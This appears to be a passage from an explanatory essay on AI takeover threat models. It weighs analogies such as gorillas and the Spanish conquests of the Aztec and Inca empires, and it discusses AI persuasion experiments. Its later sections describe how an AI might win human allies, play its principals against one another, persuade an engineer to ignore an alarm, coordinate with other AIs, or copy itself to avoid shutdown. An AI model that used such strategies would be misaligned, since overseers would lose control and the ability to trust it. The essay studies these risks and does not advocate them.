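The repaired argument also shows that people would have an advantage gorillas lack. Gorillas can't read our books, so nothing humans discover makes gorillas more capable, but people could use whatever an AI discovered and published. They could also use less independent AI tools against a more independent system. That advantage would shrink if AIs kept their discoveries secret, or if people could no longer understand those discoveries.

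### Did abilities jump between chimpanzees and humans?

A human brain is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general design, yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to catch termites. Yudkowsky infers from this that a modest improvement to an AI could also have enormous effects, and that a system might pass through the human range very quickly.

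Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology or accumulate culture, so they were bad at both and large improvements were still easy to make. Once our ancestors began to benefit from these abilities, evolution improved them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. They should already have found most of the easy improvements, so any very powerful system should follow one that is only slightly less powerful. Christiano expected the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

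Yudkowsky, who debated the essay with Christiano in writing in 2021, doesn't attribute the difference to what evolution selected for. Evolution didn't select humans for nuclear physics either, but brains selected for making stone tools and outwitting one another turned out to be good at it. Developers might similarly aim for one useful ability and get a much more general one they hadn't planned.

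The two disagree about whether developers who pursue usefulness will also steadily improve whatever would make an AI powerful. If developers will, Christiano's expectation is reasonable. But if the important ability depends on something that brings no profit until it is nearly complete, developers could miss it for years, just as evolution long failed to produce it.

Culture may be such an ability. Being a good learner is of little use to an ape whose companions know nothing worth copying, and in Henrich's models, knowledge accumulates only when enough people can learn from one another. A small improvement in the brain could carry a species past that point and transform its way of life. This would explain why the change looks so abrupt, and it would make the human case a poor guide to AI, because a system trained on human writing is already past that point. Grace adds that, even if some powerful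 mental invention separated humans from chimpanzees, AI researchers might not discover it at the same stage. But there could be other thresholds, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help, and comparing humans with apes can't show where those are.

Whether the change was sudden also depends on the timescale. The expansion out of Africa occupies roughly the last 1% of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but it took more than two thousand human generations.

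### What gorillas could never do

Humans design AI systems, but gorillas did not design humans, and Carlsmith considers this difference more important than his point about mice. Gorillas did nothing deliberate to steer human evolution, whereas people can choose which AI systems to build, what to train them on and what to connect them to. People can also test a system before using it and examine its internal workings, though they still understand little of what they find there.

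Russell would agree, since his own plan depends on this difference. He told the NZ Herald that losing control isn't inevitable if we do things the right way. In *Human Compatible* he proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let themselves be switched off. He uses the gorilla problem to argue for taking this work seriously and doesn't present it as a forecast.

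But being able to steer a process doesn't guarantee the intended result. Carlsmith himself finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". Evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving children, but humans now use contraception. Developers have better methods than evolution and can look ahead, but they still select for behaviour they can measure and may get motives they didn't intend.

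Gorillas also can't negotiate. People who think AIs might trade with us often hear the reply that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) asks why not. The usual explanation is that ants are so weak that they have nothing we need, or nothing we couldn't take.

Grace thinks this is wrong, because ants could clear pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels and chase other insects away from crops. We can't force them to do this work. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Her estimates are rough, but ants could still be cheap if they cost several times as much.

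We can't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. People do trade with animals that understand an exchange. At a temple in Bali, macaques steal visitors' sunglasses and phones and return them for food.

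AIs and humans can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace argues that even if a superintelligence's thoughts were as far beyond us as ours are beyond ants, a useful bargain wouldn't require all of its concepts, since even a warning to move out of the way can save both sides trouble.

Being able to talk to AIs wouldn't help people forever if they had nothing to offer. Grace accepts that AIs may eventually do everything humans can do, and that we might then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because AIs could become very powerful before they could do every human job better or more cheaply. A powerful AI might also break a bargain it no longer needed.

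An animal that is useful and understands instructions can still be replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Unlike horses, people can own land, hire lawyers and vote on how quickly machines are adopted, but they would have to use these powers before they lost the ability to enforce the results.

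## How did a few hundred Europeans bring down empires?

Spaniards and Mexicans had the same kind of brain, so the fall of the Aztec Empire can't be explained by a difference in natural intelligence, as human control over gorillas might be. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) looked for another explanation in three campaigns, because he wanted to know whether an AI could take over the world without vastly better technology. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had brought down an empire of several million people. Pizarro entered the still larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade.

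Technology is part of Kokotajlo's explanation, but he considers the Europeans' lead modest. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men could still die and powder could run out. Some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than he did. He therefore also credits the Europeans' strategic and diplomatic skill. He thinks this skill came from experience, because it would be too great a coincidence for so many born commanders to come from one small region within a few decades.

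Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and calls this second cause a guess. When readers pointed out how much disease had helped the Spaniards, he added the caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long history books and withdrew the caveat, writing that his original claims had been correct.

Many historians now object to the question itself. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) writes that scholars spent centuries misleadingly asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. In the newer books, historians ask how people of many different origins came to fight on the same side, each for their own reasons.

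### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with 11 ships, 16 horses and about 500 men. The governor of Cuba had told him only to trade and explore, so he soon became a rebel by setting out to conquer. In July he sent one ship to Spain to win the king's approval, scuttled the rest so that his men couldn't turn back, and marched inland.

Cortés was heading for Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 people on an island in a lake. Its inhabitants, the Mexica, usually called Aztecs, dominated central Mexico and collected tribute from dozens of other cities. On the way he reached Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans fought him briefly and then became his most important allies.

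Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519, and its ruler, Moctezuma, gave him a palace to stay in. Cortés later claimed that he had arrested Moctezuma within about a week and governed the empire through him for more than five months. Kokotajlo repeats this story, but the historian Camilla Townsend doubts it in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She points out that the Spaniards relied on the city for every meal, and that one of Cortés's captains remembered that nobody could go a musket-shot from their quarters without permission. Cortés also had a legal reason to exaggerate. The king of Spain could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped Cortés to say that Moctezuma had submitted before his people "rebelled". Townsend thinks the arrest took place around April 1520.

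Then a second Spanish army, about twice the size of the first, landed on the coast to arrest Cortés. He left part of his force in the city, defeated the new army's commander, Pánfilo de Narváez, in a surprise attack, and persuaded most of Narváez's men to join him. While Cortés was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred unarmed Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. Cortés got back in but could not hold out. Moctezuma died, and accounts disagree about whether Spaniards or his own people killed him. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along a causeway. Between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

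The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. If they had turned on them instead, the expedition would probably have ended there. Over the following months, smallpox swept through central Mexico and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. At least ten Spanish ships arrived with men, horses and gunpowder.

Cortés also needed control of the lake to take the island city. His shipbuilder designed thirteen small warships, and Tlaxcalans cut and shaped the timber in their own forests. In February 1521 about 8,000 porters, guarded by 20,000 warriors, carried the pieces more than 60 miles over the mountains to Tetzcoco, near the lake. About 40,000 local people worked there in shifts for fifty days, digging a canal 12 feet deep and nearly one and three-quarter miles long to float the finished ships to the water. The Spaniards couldn't have done this work themselves, and it isn't clear that they planned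 the canal.

On 28 April Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up 0.5 to 1.2% of the attacking army. Nobody counted the allies carefully, but even if the estimates of their numbers are several times too high, the great majority of the attackers were not Spanish.

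During the siege, the brigantines sank canoes and cut off supplies, while soldiers fought their way along the causeways and tore down the city as they advanced. At one point the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of the allies went home, though they soon came back. The siege ended on 13 August 1521, when Cuauhtémoc, the last Mexica ruler, surrendered.

### The capture of Atahualpa

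Pizarro succeeded in Peru on his third attempt. His first voyage, in 1524, turned back on the coast of what is now Colombia, and his second reached the Inca town of Tumbes but was much too small to attack an empire. By the time he returned, a devastating epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, had fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won.

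Atahualpa was camped with his army near the town of Cajamarca. He knew the Spaniards were coming and let them through mountain passes where his soldiers could easily have stopped them. He had tens of thousands of men and they had 168, 62 of them on horseback. Kokotajlo thinks Pizarro got this close because he had promised he came in peace.

On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, few of whom carried serious weapons. Pizarro had hidden his men in the buildings around it. A friar walked out and told Atahualpa to accept Christianity. When Atahualpa threw the friar's book to the ground, the Spaniards fired their few guns and charged. Horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing. The attendants couldn't get out through the narrow gates. Within a couple of hours thousands of them were dead and Atahualpa was a prisoner, while no Spaniard had died.

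Atahualpa's army was intact, but it didn't attack, presumably because that would have put his life at risk. He offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver. He kept giving orders from captivity, including one to kill Huáscar. His subjects delivered about 6 tonnes of gold and 12 tonnes of silver. In July 1533 the Spaniards, who by then had reinforcements, strangled him anyway.

That November they entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, where many people had supported Huáscar and were glad to be rid of Atahualpa's generals. Pizarro made another brother, Manco, emperor and ruled through him. The Spaniards had gained control by seizing the man the main Inca army obeyed and then joining the side that had lost the civil war, not by defeating that army in one great battle.

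### Steel, horses and ships

The Mexica almost certainly did not take the Spaniards for gods, although this is the popular explanation for their defeat. Townsend traces the spread of that story to Cortés's chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas and published his account in 1552. Cortés never claimed that anyone had taken him for a god. The story that he arrived in the year the god Quetzalcoatl was due to return dates from decades after the war. Mexica warriors seem to have despised the Spaniards as men but taken their weapons very seriously. They made extra-long spears to bring down horses, learned to zigzag their canoes to avoid gunfire, and sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no ammunition for it.

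Townsend, whose 2019 book *Fifth Sun* retells Mexica history from texts in the Mexica's own language, thinks technology was decisive. Crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour, while arrows mostly failed to get through steel. On open ground, three horses could be enough for Spaniards in a desperate position to rout their enemies. The Spaniards fought for several weeks in the 1521 campaign before Cortés recorded the first death in his company. Townsend concludes that the Mexica were bound to lose eventually, to Cortés or to whoever came after him. She attributes the technological gap to the much earlier start of farming in Eurasia, not to any difference in intelligence.

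The Spaniards' advantage depended heavily on terrain. The Mexica killed hundreds of them on the causeways, where horses were of little use, and on at least two occasions local forces ambushed and killed more than forty in narrow gorges. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that many of Cortés's men swapped steel armour for local cotton armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. He also said that guns took two minutes to reload. Dyck notes that in Peru, Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

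Matthew Restall, whose 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* changed how many historians teach the subject, is more suspicious of explanations based on weapons. He grants that weapons mattered, but SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes his view that using them to explain everything is a modern form of the old belief in European superiority. In Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), a reviewer complained that Restall sometimes attacked straw men, since few of his readers still believed the cruder myths. Townsend doesn't think weapons explain everything, because she accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies.

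She also counts more than weapons as technology. Ships mattered most, because they could keep bringing Spaniards. Cortés could lose half his army in one night and rebuild it within a year, while the Mexica could not strike Cuba or Spain. The 500 local warriors in Kokotajlo's thought experiment would have had Cortés's swords and horses but not this supply line. If they had failed, it might have been as much for lack of reinforcements as for lack of diplomatic skill.

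### Smallpox

Restall lists five factors that together explain the conquests better than weapons alone, and he puts epidemic disease first. Most Spaniards had caught smallpox as children and were immune, while nobody in Mexico or Peru had ever been exposed to it.

One argument for giving disease less weight in the fall of Mexico is that Cortés controlled the empire before the epidemic began. This relies on his claim that he arrested Moctezuma in November 1519. If Townsend is right that the arrest came in April 1520, Cortés controlled Moctezuma for only a couple of months before the Mexica drove him out, and he had no secure hold on the empire before the disease came.

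Townsend doesn't think smallpox decided the war, because it struck both the Mexica and their enemies. But equal losses could still have hurt the Mexica more, since a besieged city suffers more from disease and hunger than an army that can draw on the countryside. When rulers of allied towns died, Cortés also gained a say in who succeeded them. Nobody can calculate how the siege would have gone without the epidemic, but it seems quite possible that such a large coalition would have won.

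In Peru the case for disease is much stronger. Without the epidemic that killed Huayna Capac and his heir, there might have been no civil war. Pizarro would then have faced a settled emperor, with no defeated faction looking for help. Historians usually identify the disease as smallpox, although the descriptions are too vague to be certain. Either way, "chaos and disruption" is a fair description of Peru in 1532, and Kokotajlo seems to have been wrong to withdraw that caveat for Peru.

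His best evidence that conquerors could succeed without help from disease is Albuquerque, who benefited from neither plague nor civil war. But Albuquerque wanted harbours and did not try to bring down an empire.

### Whose war was it?

The Tlaxcalans saw the siege of Tenochtitlan as a chance to destroy an old enemy. Ixtlilxochitl, a prince of Tetzcoco, joined Cortés partly to strengthen his own claim to the throne, and then organised the digging of the canal. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. Dyck reports that Restall now doubts even the phrase "native allies", because he thinks it puts the Spaniards at the centre when local leaders often made the alliances.

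Farther south, Tlaxcalan and other Nahuatl-speaking allies also far outnumbered the Spaniards in the invasion of Guatemala in the 1520s, and thousands of Cañari warriors accompanied one of Pizarro's captains to Quito. The Cañari had a grievance against Atahualpa, who had punished them brutally for siding with Huáscar.

Townsend accepts all this but argues that the allies stayed because of Spanish technology. Before Tlaxcala made peace, Cortés burned more than ten of its villages, and its people could not protect their families from mounted raids. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, he attacked towns that sided with the Mexica and treated well those that submitted. Moctezuma's offer of a year without taxes was a much weaker incentive.

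The clearest disagreement is over why the allies who deserted during the siege came back. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days, and the allies returned once the eight days had passed. Townsend points out that in Cortés's account they returned just after a new ship had brought powder and crossbows. The timing suggests that the supplies influenced them, but Cortés wanted the king to send more and had good reason to emphasise their effect. The allies may also have returned because they could see the city was starving.

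These explanations differ less than they seem to. Restall emphasises the choices of the people who made up 99% of the army, while Townsend emphasises why those choices were sensible. Local hatred alone had not been enough, since Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without defeating them. The Spaniards had also already failed to hold the city with the help of only a few thousand Tlaxcalans. Horsemen were much more effective with tens of thousands of infantry behind them, and they made the infantry more effective too.

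Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited divisions among the Spaniards, as the Spaniards did with everybody else. The Spaniards were certainly divided enough. Cortés had to fight an army of his own countrymen, and the conquerors of Peru later fought a civil war in which Pizarro was murdered. Kokotajlo attributes the difference partly to Spanish cunning but mostly to other causes, which he doesn't specify. One of them was probably that a Mexican or Peruvian ruler could only affect the Spaniards nearby. If he helped one captain destroy another, the winner could still send to Panama or Cuba for more men.

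The allies also had little reason to think they were helping to found a Spanish empire. In 1521 there were about a thousand Spaniards in a region of millions. Tlaxcala's leaders had good reason to believe they were the senior partners, and for a while that was nearly true.

### What the Spaniards had learned

By the time Cortés reached Mexico, Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, Hispaniola and Cuba. They had practised finding a divided country, taking a ruler hostage and giving orders through him. Pizarro had spent more than twenty years in the Caribbean and Panama and knew what Cortés had done, while Atahualpa, as far as historians can tell, had never heard of Mexico.

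This supports Kokotajlo's claim about experience, but part of the Europeans' advantage was information rather than skill. Townsend writes that Europeans could read printed reports about the Americas from 1511, and that the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica treasures in Brussels in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell. The Mexica at that time had no settled word for the strangers. Writing wasn't essential, however, since Pizarro couldn't read but could learn from men who had taken part in earlier conquests.

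Moctezuma was not naive either. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and he sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats. Couriers reported on Cortés's progress throughout the march. Townsend argues that Moctezuma judged the military position correctly but had no good choice, and that he let the Spaniards in because a battle outside his own capital was too risky. He could probably have won through superior numbers, but only with heavy losses, and subject cities that saw the Mexica struggle against a few hundred strangers might have revolted.

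Inexperience is an easier explanation for Atahualpa's mistake. He had no reason to expect that 168 men, surrounded by an army, would attack an emperor in the middle of his own country. But this kind of surprise attack worked best the first time. Experience was an advantage that the Europeans' opponents could also gain, and in several places they did.

### Portuguese ports

In Asia, nearly everyone the Portuguese fought already had guns. Albuquerque took Goa, on the west coast of India, in March 1510, lost it to the Sultan of Bijapur within months and retook it in November. He captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, in 1511, and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Like Cortés, he used local quarrels. Timoji, an Indian privateer, suggested the attack on Goa and helped him carry it out.

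J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, interprets these successes differently from Kokotajlo. In his 2019 book *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. According to London Review Bookshop's description of the book, Europeans controlled sea routes in Asia largely because the great land powers didn't care much about war and trade at sea. The Mughal and Chinese emperors drew their revenue mainly from farmland, so a European fort on the coast was a minor problem for them and sometimes useful. *Myths of military revolution*, an article whose abstract makes the same argument, attributes European expansion to local allies and especially to deference towards strong non-Western states.

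The New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* quotes Sharman's remark that Europeans were realistic about their poor chances against Asian armies. They deferred to Asian rulers and asked their permission. The Portuguese at Macau, for instance, lived under Chinese authority and paid rent.

Sharman's argument fits Asia better than Mexico. He treats the Americas as an exception and explains their conquest mainly by disease and alliances. The *Asian Review of Books* review of *Empires of the Weak* describes the Americas as decimated by European diseases in the decades before the conquest. That is true of the Caribbean islands and partly true of Peru, but smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only in 1520, after the war had begun. If Townsend is right about horses and steel, the Spaniards did have a military advantage in Mexico, even if the Portuguese in India did not.

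### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. His best argument is that when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, he guessed that there would be similar stories from the same period, and he found Albuquerque the same morning. That is some evidence of a pattern, but he was searching for successes, so he could not learn from the search how many expeditions had failed. He also argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no other empires for the conquistadors to fail against. When an audience member at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

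Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, the port that guards the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade. He attacked with about 1,000 Portuguese and several hundred Indian soldiers, but their scaling ladders broke under the weight of the men, and he gave up after half a day. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea, and by the middle of the century merchants were again shipping large quantities of pepper through it to Egypt.

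The Portuguese did worse against China. In 1521 a Ming fleet blockaded a Portuguese squadron near what is now Hong Kong, and the survivors escaped in three ships. Another squadron arrived in 1522, lost two ships and fled. Chinese workshops then copied Portuguese cannons. Portugal and Spain committed far larger armies to North Africa than any they sent overseas, and both spent huge sums there for little gain. In 1578 the King of Portugal died there with much of his army.

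Narváez got a second chance in 1528, when he landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men to look for another empire as rich as Mexico. They found no gold and too little food, lost contact with their ships, ate their horses and put to sea on home-made rafts. Four survivors walked into Spanish Mexico in 1536.

Hernando de Soto's expedition is a better test of the theory about experience. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and in 1539 he landed in Florida with over 600 men and more than 200 horses, a much stronger force than Pizarro's. He used the same methods, seizing chiefs and making them provide food and porters. Townsend lists his battles among the Spanish victories against large numbers, and he usually won. But each chief controlled only a small area, so capturing one could not give him control of the whole region. De Soto died by the Mississippi in 1542, about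 half his men never came back, and Spain gained no colony from the expedition.

In southern Chile, Spaniards faced people who had learned from them. Lautaro, a Mapuche, had worked as a groom for the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and knew how horses tired and how cavalry charged. In 1553 he sent fresh groups of warriors against Valdivia's men one after another until the horses were exhausted, and his warriors killed the whole party, including Valdivia. The Mapuche later became excellent horsemen. After another victory in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of every town south of the Biobío River, and Spain accepted the river as a border in 1641.

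Something similar happened in Virginia. The New York Review of Books describes Paquiquineo, a local man who had lived among the Spaniards for years and become a Catholic. In 1570 he returned as the translator for a Jesuit mission. Once the ships had left, he led an attack that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II gave up exploring that coast.

Some expeditions failed for reasons that had little to do with resistance. In 1534 Alvarado, the man responsible for the massacre in Tenochtitlan, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire. According to Dyck, he crossed the Andes in snow that killed many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come, and then found that one of Pizarro's partners had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 until they lost it in 1556.

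So many expeditions failed, including several with larger forces than Pizarro's. Kokotajlo is still right that Europeans had a striking record against large American empires. A third, the Tarascan kingdom in western Mexico, submitted in 1522 with hardly any fighting. But three empires are a small sample, and the cases weren't independent. The Tarascans gave in after seeing what had happened to Tenochtitlan, and Pizarro copied Cortés.

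Spaniards conquered the largest and richest states in the Americas within a few years, while much smaller peoples held them off for generations, which is also not what a simple comparison of strength would predict. An empire had a ruler to capture, a tribute system to take over and resentful subjects who could supply an army. The Mapuche in Chile had none of these, and defeating one group did not oblige the next to surrender. The empires' gold also attracted reinforcements that did not come to Florida or Chile.

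### How long control took

Restall uses the phrase "myth of completion" for the belief that Spaniards quickly finished the conquest. The dates below show how long organised resistance continued after the victories that textbooks usually treat as the end.

| Region | Early Spanish success | Later resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Mexico | Fall of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Chichimeca War, 1550–1590 |
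| Guatemala | Alvarado's invasion, 1524 | A second Kaqchikel uprising, 1533–1535 |
| Peru | Capture of Cuzco, 1533 | Inca state at Vilcabamba until 1572 |
| Chile | Foundation of Santiago, 1541 | Mapuche independence until the 1880s |
| Yucatán and northern Guatemala | Foundation of Mérida, 1542 | Itza Maya kingdom until 1697 |

The Kaqchikel had been Alvarado's allies against their neighbours but turned against him because he demanded gold and labour. The Itza survived partly because they lived deep in the forest and had little that Spaniards wanted. Cortés passed through their island capital in 1525, but Spanish soldiers did not take the city until 1697, 176 years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. They used the same method, building a warship on the shore of the lake.

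Even in central Mexico, Spaniards at first governed through the existing lords and collected much the same tribute. Townsend cites the historian James Lockhart, who found from Nahuatl documents of the 1550s that communities still ran their affairs largely as they had before the war. For many farmers, the Spanish victory in 1521 replaced one distant overlord with another. Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges, although, as Kokotajlo notes, the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies once they no longer needed them. By then the allies were much less able to object. Over the following century, repeated epidemics, war and forced labour killed most of central Mexico's population, perhaps as much as 90%, while settlers kept arriving.

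In Peru, the Incas nearly reversed the conquest. Manco, the emperor Pizarro had installed, escaped in 1536 after the Spaniards abused and humiliated him. He raised an army that some witnesses put at 100,000 or more and besieged Cuzco, where there were fewer than 200 Spaniards. His generals wiped out four columns that Pizarro sent to relieve the city. The defenders held out for about ten months with help from the Cañari, the Chachapoya and even some Inca nobles, until many of Manco's men had to go home to plant crops and another Spanish army arrived from Chile.

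## Would the conquest pattern carry over to AI?

Kokotajlo argues from the conquests that an AI could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. The Cañari, Chachapoya and Inca nobles who helped a few Spaniards hold Cuzco fit his argument. He was responding to colleagues who thought an AI that started in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need either godlike technology or a period of growth far faster than the rest of the world's. In their view, if it took control of one small country and attacked from there, the great powers would crush it together.

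In his talk on the conquistadors, Kokotajlo instead describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror defeats one rival or wins that rival over, then uses the combined forces against the next. People join partly because they expect others to join. The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices like this, which people settle on without discussion because each expects the rest to do the same. Kokotajlo thinks a conqueror succeeds by becoming a more obvious choice than the other claimants to the throne.

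### Eight doublings

In two years, Cortés's force grew from about 500 men to perhaps 100,000, nearly all of them local allies:

100,000 ÷ 500 = 200 ≈ 2^7.6

That is 200-fold growth, or slightly less than eight doublings. Cortés could start out weaker than Mexico as a whole because he only needed enough people for the next fight and an outcome that brought in more.

A group of 500 people would need to double only 24 times to reach the world's population of 8 billion. One reader of Kokotajlo's talk suggested that the extent of a conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the conquerors' advantage, once that advantage passes some threshold. The reader compared conquerors to billionaires, who would probably be about a thousand times richer in a world a thousand times larger, even though they are not a million times cleverer than everyone else. Kokotajlo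 agreed. He would have guessed from a list of the Spaniards' equipment that they could beat a force ten times their size, but they brought down empires about 10,000 times larger.

Each doubling can also fail. Cortés himself went backwards once, on the night he fled Tenochtitlan. If each doubling has a 90% chance of success, a conqueror completes eight in a row 43% of the time and 24 only 8% of the time. At 99% each, the chance of completing all 24 rises to 79%. Cortés's victory proves that such growth is possible, but we can't infer from it the chance of success at each step, which might be quite different for an AI.

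Another reader asked why no empire has covered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that nobody owns all the money either, although having money makes it easier to earn more. Large empires struggle to communicate over long distances, and their people have less reason to stay united when the remaining enemies are weak and far away. Someone else had found that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, and their empire split in a war of succession within a generation. An AI could send orders around the world in a fraction of a second, so distance would hardly limit it, but it might still have trouble keeping its allies together.

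### Could an AI win allies?

Kokotajlo says that victories bring allies, but the Tlaxcalans already had their own reasons to fight the Mexica. An AI that exploited existing rivalries could likewise gain supporters without attacking anyone, and so avoid the warning that an early victory would give everyone else. Companies and governments already compete to use the best AI. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge, which could happen without anyone knowing that they were helping an AI take over.

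Researchers can at least measure how well AI persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a neutral chat on another topic.

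| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four rounds against 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
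| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 13 |

The AI owed most of its lead to writing speed, even though people could not read any faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

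In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers to raise money for Save the Children from participants who had each received a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

These effects are large for one short conversation, but Cortés needed allies who would risk their lives for him over many months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI could talk to the same person every day, but nobody has tested whether the effects would build up. We also can't tell from these averages whether an AI could persuade one particular engineer to ignore an alarm, which might matter more than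 shifting the opinions of thousands of voters.

Cortés could back up his persuasion by burning a village or protecting it. An AI with money or useful inventions could also offer rewards, and it would not need interpreters as Cortés did. But playing people against each other works best when they don't tell each other what they have heard. Two companies that used the same AI could find out that it had told them different things, especially if somebody kept records of its conversations.

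### Would AIs take each other's side?

People might also try to divide AIs, as Cortés divided his enemies. AIs from rival companies may have different goals, and a loyal one could watch for signs that another was planning to seize power. This is one reason some sceptics think a single hostile AI would have little success. But copies of the same model might share a goal, and AIs might find ways to make promises to each other that people could not check or match. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had worked together on an unauthorised attack, though cooperating on one attack is much less than forming a lasting alliance against people.

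The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that AIs could fight people without first forming a state. They might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money through digital currencies and vote online on what to do next. A conflict could also resemble a civil war in which loosely organised groups disrupt a government. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to coordinate. In an example he borrows from Schelling, a mob of twenty fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate.

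People could fail to coordinate as easily as AIs could. People outside any AI company greatly outnumber its staff and could stop a dangerous system if they acted together, but each government might hesitate to switch off an AI that its rivals were still using.

### An AI has no Cuba

The Mexica could kill Spaniards in Mexico but could not attack the ports from which more sailed. An AI has no such base outside human reach. It runs on computers that people own and electricity that people generate, and it needs technicians to replace the parts that fail. The Spaniards were most like an AI in this respect while they depended on Tenochtitlan for food, and they had to flee when the city's people rose against them.

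Owners can use this advantage only if they notice the danger in time and are willing to act. An AI might copy itself to other computers, or people might steal copies and run them elsewhere. Switching it off would also disrupt hospitals, banks and armies once they relied on it. Software companies already spread important services over many machines so that one failure can't stop them, which also makes the services harder to shut down deliberately.

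The East India Company may therefore be a better comparison than Cortés, because it worked inside the Indian economy for more than a century before it ruled much territory. In 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men against some 50,000. He had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. An AI could gain control in a similar way, by becoming a useful partner and then taking over work its partners no longer wanted to do. But the Company, like Cortés, had support from abroad, including ships, shareholders and soldiers.

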